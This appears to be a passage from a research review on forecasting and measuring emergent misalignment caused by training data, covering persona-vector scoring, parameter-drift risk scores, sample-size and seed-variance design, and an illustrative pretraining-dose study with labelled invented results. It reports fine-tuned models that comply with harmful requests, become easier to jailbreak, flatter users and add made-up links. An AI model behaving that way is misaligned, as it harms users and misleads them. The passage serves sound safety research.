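Filtering did not clearly improve behavior in conversation. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model converses with the target and another rates how concerning the target's behavior is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on filtered data. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned versions is indistinguishable from zero. In audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version scored slightly worse than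 the unfiltered one.

The choice of model partly explains this. Filtering had improved GPT-4.1's multiple-choice result by only 0.11 points, so there was little for an audit to detect. Auditing Qwen3.5-4B, where the improvement was ten times larger, would be a better test of whether the multiple-choice results carry over. There is reason to doubt that they do, because in OpenAI's experiment with documents about misbehaving AI, effects on two-choice questions also mostly disappeared in realistic chats.

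### Reading the data or running a small experiment

A small experiment can predict more than a language model's judgment can. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show one trait at a time and measured how 23 others changed. Some side effects were surprising. For instance, fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperative behavior made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

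The researchers scored each way of predicting the side effects with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the predicted and actual changes have the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, whether it used its own intuition or a theory they supplied. Known correlations between human personality traits did about as well, at 0.32. The best predictor, at 0.71, was the result of applying the same fine-tuning to other models.

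One method tells the model in a system prompt to show the trait, then tests it for side effects. This gave 0.58 and needed no training. However, a developer can do it only after working out which trait the data teaches. Putting eight examples in the prompt instead avoids that problem, but it gave 0.67 for a base model and only 0.16 for its instruction-tuned version. All the fine-tuning examples in these experiments showed the target trait, so the experiments did not test data in which only some examples show it.

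### Projection difference

Projection difference predicts how a training example will move a model along a persona vector, a direction in its activations that represents a trait such as "evil". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups. In practice, one group consists of answers that show the trait and the other of answers that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). For a question *x* with training answer *y*, the score is:

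v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, a is the model's activation and y′ is the answer the model already gives. The formula subtracts the projection of the model's own answer because training on something the model already does changes little. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer has 2.5, while another training answer has 1.5 and the model's own has −0.5. The differences are 0.5 and 2.0, so the second answer, though milder, should push the model further. The vector filter, which leaves out the model's own answer, would rank them in the opposite order.

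Kowal and colleagues derived this score from Concept Influence by leaving out the Hessian and the term that links the test question to the training example through the model's parameters. The simplified score estimates how strongly training on the example would push the activations along v, using the difference between the two answers' activations.

To compute projection difference, a developer needs access to the model's activations and must generate an answer to every training question, but doesn't need to fine-tune the model. In the retraining tests by Kowal and colleagues, projection difference worked in some cases where the vector filter failed, but it was less reliable than influence functions when the data was far from the test questions. This is a serious weakness for forecasting emergent misalignment, where the bad data and the resulting misbehavior concern different subjects.

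### Simulating training with an average activation

*From Data to Behavior* replaces fine-tuning with a simulation. The method runs the untrained model over the dataset, takes the activation at the last token of each example, and averages these activations at every layer. It then adds the average *m*, multiplied by a strength *c*, to the model's activations while the model answers test questions:

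new activation = a + c × m

The forecast is the rate of bad answers under this intervention. Part of the test used data with a hidden bias toward pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The researchers had removed every visible connection to the subject from this data. The rest of the test used harmless instructions and code. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Training data | Measured rate | Before training | Forecast | After training |
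|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias toward pandas | Names it as favorite | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Bias toward the UK | Names it as favorite | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Bias toward Reagan | Names him as favorite | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Bias toward New York City | Names it as favorite | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Instructions with safety topics | Unsafe answers | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions without safety topics | Unsafe answers | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
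| Secure code | Unsafe answers | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | Unsafe answers | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

Seven of the eight forecasts had the right direction, but all eight were for increases, so always predicting an increase would have done equally well. The forecast sizes were sometimes close and sometimes very far off. Unsafe answers rose most after training on secure code, yet the forecast for it was one of the lowest.

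The way the researchers chose the strength, *c*, may explain why they never forecast a decrease. They report the "best result" for values of *c* from 0 to 8. In the published results for the two instruction datasets, this was the highest rate they found, not the one closest to the actual rate. Because the model is unchanged when *c* is 0, the highest rate can't be lower than the starting rate. The forecast also depends heavily on *c*. For instructions without safety topics, it was 46.9% when *c* was 1, 52.1% at 2 and 1.1% at 3, where the model's text probably became incoherent.

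The simulation took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning. The researchers did not test mixtures of biased and normal data, which they expect to be harder to predict. If 1% of the examples are biased, the average activation moves 1% of the way from the normal average to the biased one, and a shift that small could easily be lost in noise.

Activations may also help predict where misalignment will appear. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer each question afterward. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The method still requires the training run, because they fitted the predictions to scores from the fine-tuned model, but it can estimate scores for untested questions.

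### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data makes forecasting easier because each pair of answers shows what training will reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) forecast the effects of training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, and grouped features that tend to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more often its features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They did this separately for different kinds of answers, and compared each kind with the rest of the data to correct for general differences such as length.

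They then trained the model and measured how the features in its own answers had changed. The forecast changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. This is the most accurate forecast of the size of a change in any of these studies, but it predicts the activity of internal features on prompts from the same dataset, which doesn't convert into a rate of harmful answers.

The analysis also found many pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. This led to a safety warning, which proved correct when preference training made the model easier to jailbreak. Goodfire's researchers traced a similar fault in OLMo 2 to its preference data, but only after training.

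A second version of the method looks for effects on particular kinds of prompt, which often make up about 0.1% of the data. Its forecasts accounted for 58% of the variation. Bhalla and colleagues expected a weaker result because such rare examples may not noticeably change the model, but four undesirable habits they picked from these forecasts became more common. These included flattering users who proposed speculative physics and adding made-up links to answers on sensitive topics. The four are among the few successful forecasts for such small shares, though the researchers chose them because they were especially striking.

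A trait's frequency in the training data is not enough to predict its frequency in the model's answers. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and 5% of the preference prompts to express an artificial trait. For one such trait, about half of the trained model's answers on a set of benchmarks mentioned goblins.

Reducing the predicted problems was also harder than predicting them. Penalizing harmful compliance in the training reward made several models refuse more harmful requests than they had before preference training. For the four rarer habits, the best intervention reduced the problem on average, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically significant.

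### Scoring examples by parameter drift

Parameter-drift scoring measures whether an example pushes a model's parameters in the same direction as harmful training does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first fine-tuned a model on unsafe answers and, separately, gave it preference training for safety. The change in the parameters in each case defines a danger direction and a safety direction. They then calculated the update that each ordinary training example would cause, and scored the example for each part *m* of the network:

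score = Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

Here u is the update, d is the danger direction, and s is the safety direction, each scaled to length 1. Without this scaling, examples with short answers got misleadingly high scores.

To test the scores, the researchers divided each of the harmless datasets Dolly and Alpaca into five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on the Dolly groups, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rates fell in the predicted order in 10 of 12 such tests. With the gradient method of He and colleagues, a common comparison in attribution research, they did so in only one of six tests.

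The ranking also held for larger models, but the size of the effect differed. When the researchers used scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the riskiest group led to an attack success rate of 55.1% in a 14-billion-parameter model and 28.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

It is hard to predict from these scores how much safety will fall, partly because the fall is not proportional to how far the parameters drift in the danger direction. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, the parameters drifted quickly at first, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. The same amount of additional drift can therefore be almost harmless or very damaging, depending on how far the model has already drifted.

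### What each method requires and predicts

| Method | What must come first | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Four-signal forecaster | Many fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets | Probability of a meaningful increase |
| System prompt | Tests of the prompted model | Direction and relative size of side effects |
| Projection difference | A persona vector and the model's own answers | Direction, and a ranking of examples |
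| *From Data to Behavior* | A pass over the data and tests at several strengths | A rate, but often a very inaccurate one |
| Preferred and rejected answers | A sparse autoencoder and a pass over the preference data | Direction and size of changes in internal features |
| Parameter drift | Two reference fine-tuning runs and a gradient for each example | A ranking of examples |

Only the four-signal forecaster gives probabilities that researchers have checked against many outcomes. It also works on proprietary models, because it needs only their answers to multiple-choice questions. Most of the computation it requires is for the 154 fine-tuning runs behind its training cases, which a developer could reuse for new datasets. The methods based on activations or gradients require access to the model's internals. All of them except the comparison of preferred and rejected answers also require a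 particular harm to look for, as do most attribution scores.

Small shares create a further problem for methods that average or add up scores over a dataset. If bad examples replace good ones, the dataset score changes in proportion to their share, so a 1% share produces a tenth of the change that a 10% share does. Measured misalignment often isn't proportional to the share. In GPT-4o, it showed a threshold on ordinary questions but had almost levelled off at a 20% share under a coding prompt, so the same dataset score would have to correspond to different levels of misalignment depending on the prompt.

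## How should a study of small shares be designed?

A dose curve can serve as a forecast if the study behind it could detect small effects and the curve also predicts results that the researchers did not use to fit it. Detecting small effects at shares of 1% and below takes thousands of answers per model, several training runs at each share, and a control trained on matching harmless text. Few existing studies have all three.

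### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time after clean training and 2% of the time after training on a small harmful share. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of independent answers needed from each model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the power). Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation and can also simulate cases where some questions are hard for both models.

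| Rise in the misalignment rate | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |

A study that compares models trained on five different harmful shares with a clean model has five chances of a false alarm. Holm's procedure is a common correction for this, and its strictest step raises the required sample size from 2,300 to about 3,400.

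A model that gives no bad answers in a test may still give them at a low rate. If its true misalignment rate were 0.68%, it would give no bad answers in a test of 440 about 5% of the time. A rate of 0.68% would mean about 7,000 bad answers in a million conversations.

These numbers hold only if the answers are independent, but many tests sample the same few prompts repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment varies across prompts, so ten answers to one prompt carry less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. If each prompt gets m answers and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is ρ, then n answers carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 44 prompts, ten answers each and a ρ of 0.3, the 440 answers are equivalent to about 119 independent ones, and after a result of zero the true rate could still be as high as about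 2.5%.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a sample from a larger population and recommends calculating standard errors by group when questions are related. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, this tripled the standard error. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes noise from differences in question difficulty that affect both models. Lowering the sampling temperature is a bad way to reduce noise because it changes the behavior under study.

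Researchers often skip these corrections. Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Researchers who used these underestimates to plan a study would need roughly three to six times as many answers as they calculated.

### Judges, thresholds and separate behaviors

The choice of judge can change a misalignment rate by more than a small harmful share does. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers from one fine-tuned model and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted as misaligned. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting that score as misaligned raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. When they averaged over the probabilities the judge gave to each possible score, the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

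Comparisons within a study depend less on the scoring threshold than the rates themselves do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tried 15 combinations of thresholds for misalignment and coherence on eight models, and the ranking never changed by more than one swap between neighbors. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that the threshold changed the rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning. However, the shape of the dose curve can still depend on the threshold, because a steady decline in the average score can look like a sudden jump in the rate when only very low scores count. A study should therefore report the average score as well as the rate.

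Judge errors also make small effects harder to detect. Suppose a judge catches 80% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A true rise from 1% to 2% then appears as a rise from 1.8% to 2.6%, and detecting it takes about 5,400 answers instead of 2,300. Real judges may be less accurate than this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two judges' agreement with a human annotator averaged about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for deception and for questions about weapons of mass destruction.

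The same benchmark measures eight behaviors separately, with 3,202 test items. It expresses each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase from the starting rate, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

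Testing every behavior equally well would require a very large number of answers. The deception rate started at 40% to 70% in these models, and at such rates it takes tens of thousands of answers to detect a rise of one percentage point. It makes sense to choose one main outcome before training, make the study large enough to detect a change in it, and check the other behaviors only for unexpected changes.

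### Variation between training runs

Collecting more answers from one trained model reduces the uncertainty about that model, but another model trained on the same data with a different random seed may behave differently. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different seeds, and three became significantly misaligned with only one of the two. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned both times, but to different degrees. Compared with versions trained on secure code, it scored 3.1 points lower on a 10-point alignment scale with one seed and 4.4 points lower with the other.

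The table shows how well a study could detect a rise in the misalignment rate from 1% to 2%, assuming that the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a percentage point and that each model gives 2,300 independent answers.

| Seeds per share | Standard error of the difference | True difference divided by its error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 points | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.56 points | 1.8 |
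| 3 | 0.46 points | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.35 points | 2.8 |

A ratio of 2.8 gives 80% power, so this study would need five seeds. It would need slightly more in practice, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. With one seed, the ratio could not exceed 1.4 even with unlimited answers.

Fine-tuning studies commonly use three seeds, as Wang and colleagues did for each of their bad-advice datasets. Pretraining studies usually use fewer, such as the two per share in Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment. The confidence intervals in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* include only the variation from the choice of test items, because each model was fine-tuned once per dataset.

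### Controls for harmless data and format

Harmless fine-tuning can also raise a misalignment score. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular but innocent tastes in art, music and architecture, and the judge classed 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. After training on 200 correct answers with a scatological theme, the rate was 4.5%. Kaczér and colleagues had reported 4.0% for insecure code. Without a control, training on innocent tastes would therefore look as dangerous as training on insecure code.

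The best control uses the same prompts as the harmful data and changes only the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used such controls for 12 of its 13 datasets, and they caused almost no misalignment. The exception was the secure-code control, which matched the insecure code only in subject and format. It produced an average shift of 0.275 in one model, while no other control exceeded 0.090 in any model.

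The texts being compared should match in form as well as subject, as the longer safe answers in Rao and colleagues' realignment experiment showed. Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight updates, an internal warning sign that earlier research had linked to emergent misalignment. A turn appeared around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior. Their evidence comes from one model and eight questions with 50 answers each, so it is better for detecting large artifacts than for measuring low rates.

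A study also needs a positive control, a dataset that should clearly change the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Qwen3.8-27B showed almost no misalignment after training on any of the 13 datasets. It also hardly acquired the sycophancy or the false claims that two of the datasets taught directly, so unusual robustness may not explain the result. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method, which trains small added matrices, reached too little of this model's unusual architecture. If harmful data seems to have no effect at any share, the fine-tuning method could likewise be the cause.

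### Do simple forecasts miss sudden safety loss?

Many attribution and forecasting scores are first-order, meaning they estimate the effect of training from the direction of its first step. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that such forecasts can miss most of the damage because the direction changes as training continues.

Their argument starts with a model whose safe behavior is already optimal. A small change in the parameters, Δθ, then reduces safety by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's answers. They assume that only a few directions matter much. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the parameters after training time t have moved by approximately:

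Δθ = −tg + ½t²(∇g)g

The first term is the initial direction, and the second describes how the path curves. If the initial direction avoids the sensitive directions but the curvature points into them, movement along them grows as t². The safety loss is proportional to the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the loss by 16, and the first tenth of training causes only one ten-thousandth of the final loss. The loss grows smoothly, but tests during training might detect nothing until late and then show what looks like a collapse.

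Each assumption is open to question. A real model's safety is unlikely to be exactly optimal, and if it isn't, safety can change in proportion to the first step, so a first-order forecast may work. Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions would suffice. They tested the few-directions assumption with gradients from 100 safe answers and found that a small number of directions dominated. But if each answer contributed one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 nonzero directions out of 4,096, so part of this result would follow from the method. They did not measure the curvature term, which would take too much computation.

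Their main experiment doesn't test the fourth-power law either. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated how far the weights had moved along sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it had no clear relationship to damage when they trained only small added matrices. Calculating the score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so in this form it can't predict damage before fine-tuning.

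Fine-tuning did not always increase harmfulness in the paper's results, although the paper concludes that it did. On a scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 it reached after training on bad medical advice. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the same problems through small added matrices, its score went from 1.11 to 1.10.

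The theory implies that a dose curve might not transfer to a different post-training recipe even when the harmful share is identical, though Springer and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose movement in a sensitive direction is x + c, where x comes from the harmful examples and c from the curvature of ordinary training. The safety loss is ½(x + c)², and subtracting the loss in a harmless control leaves ½x² + xc. If x is 0.1, the extra loss is 0.005 when c is 0 but 0.105 when c is 1, so the same harmful examples would do 21 times as much damage when c is 1.

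### A worked design

The following design would measure the effect of toxic forum posts in pretraining. Every model trains on 60 billion tokens. The 54 billion tokens of clean text are the same for all models, and the other 6 billion tokens are forum posts, some toxic and the rest harmless.

| Toxic share of all tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic tokens | 0 | 60 million | 180 million | 600 million | 1.8 billion | 6 billion |
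| Harmless forum tokens | 6 billion | 5.94 billion | 5.82 billion | 5.4 billion | 4.2 billion | 0 |

The toxic and harmless posts should match in length, topic and format, so that every model trains on the same total amount of text and the same amount of forum text. The model trained on 0% toxic posts is then the harmless-data control that Li and colleagues lacked.

The clean text must contain much less toxic data than ordinary filtered web text. If a filter leaves 0.11% toxic data, a planned comparison between 0% and 0.1% would become one between 0.11% and about 0.21%. Researchers could choose sources in which about 0.02% of documents are toxic and check a random sample of 50,000 documents, which should contain about ten toxic ones.

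The study trains 1-billion-parameter models with five seeds per share and 4-billion-parameter models with three, for 48 models in all. This takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in Tice and colleagues' experiment, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A few more small models would help separate the effect of the toxic share from the effect of the number of toxic tokens. They would train on 20 billion tokens with a toxic share of 0.9%, which is 180 million toxic tokens, as many as in the 0.3% mixture above. They would need their own control, trained on the same amount of text with no toxic posts.

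All 48 models then go through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers test each model before and after this training, because a U-shaped effect may appear only afterward. Schreiber and Goldstein's unfinished sentences suit both tests because base models and assistants can both complete them. Written answers should be the main outcome, since improvements on multiple-choice tests don't reliably carry over to audits in conversation. With 2,000 prompts, four answers to each and a ρ of 0.3, each test of a model provides the equivalent of about 4,200 independent answers. The judge would score 768,000 answers in total, fewer than the million or more in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

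Researchers could also test the fourth-power law by saving several copies of each model during post-training and measuring how far the log-probability of a fixed set of safe answers has fallen in each copy. Plotted against training time on logarithmic axes, this drop should have a slope of 4 if the theory is right, 2 if training moves steadily along a sensitive direction from an optimum, and 1 if safety was not optimal to begin with.

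### Fitting and scoring the curves

Before training, the researchers write down three candidate formulas for the misalignment rate at share s:

- Linear: a + bs
- Threshold: a up to share c, then a + b(s − c)
- U-shaped: a + bs + ds², where b is negative and d is positive if there is a dip

They fit each formula to the small models' results at every share except 1%, separately for before and after post-training, and then use it to predict the rate at 1%. In the following invented results after post-training, the fitted U-shaped formula has no dip.

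| Toxic share | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% (held out) | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, measured | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Linear fit | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| Threshold fit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| U-shaped fit | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Larger models, measured | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 8.0% |

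The held-out result is too imprecise to distinguish between the formulas. Their predictions span about 0.3 points, while the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.24 points if results vary by half a point between seeds. Distinguishing the linear curve from the threshold would take roughly 20 seeds. But a developer may only need to know whether 1% toxic text is acceptable. Kaplan's method includes equivalence tests for this purpose, which check whether a difference lies within preset limits. The 90% interval for the difference between 0% and 1% toxic text runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 points, so the study could rule out a change of more than one point in the small models, but not a change of half a point.

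The larger models are a harder test of the small-model curves, which the researchers apply to them unchanged. They compare the curves' errors with those of a baseline forecast that toxic text has no effect. Over all six shares, the linear curve has a typical error of 1.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the baseline, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the 3% and 10% shares. At a 1% share, the linear curve predicts a rate of 2.3% and the baseline predicts 2.0%, while the true rate is 4.1%. The researchers therefore have to report the errors for each share separately.

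In this example, the larger models follow a saturating curve, which none of the three formulas can describe. A real study should include a saturating formula as a fourth candidate from the start. It should also fit all four formulas to the results from the clean models and from shares of 1% and above, then use them to predict the results at 0.1% and 0.3%. Most existing dose curves would have to be extended downward in the same way.
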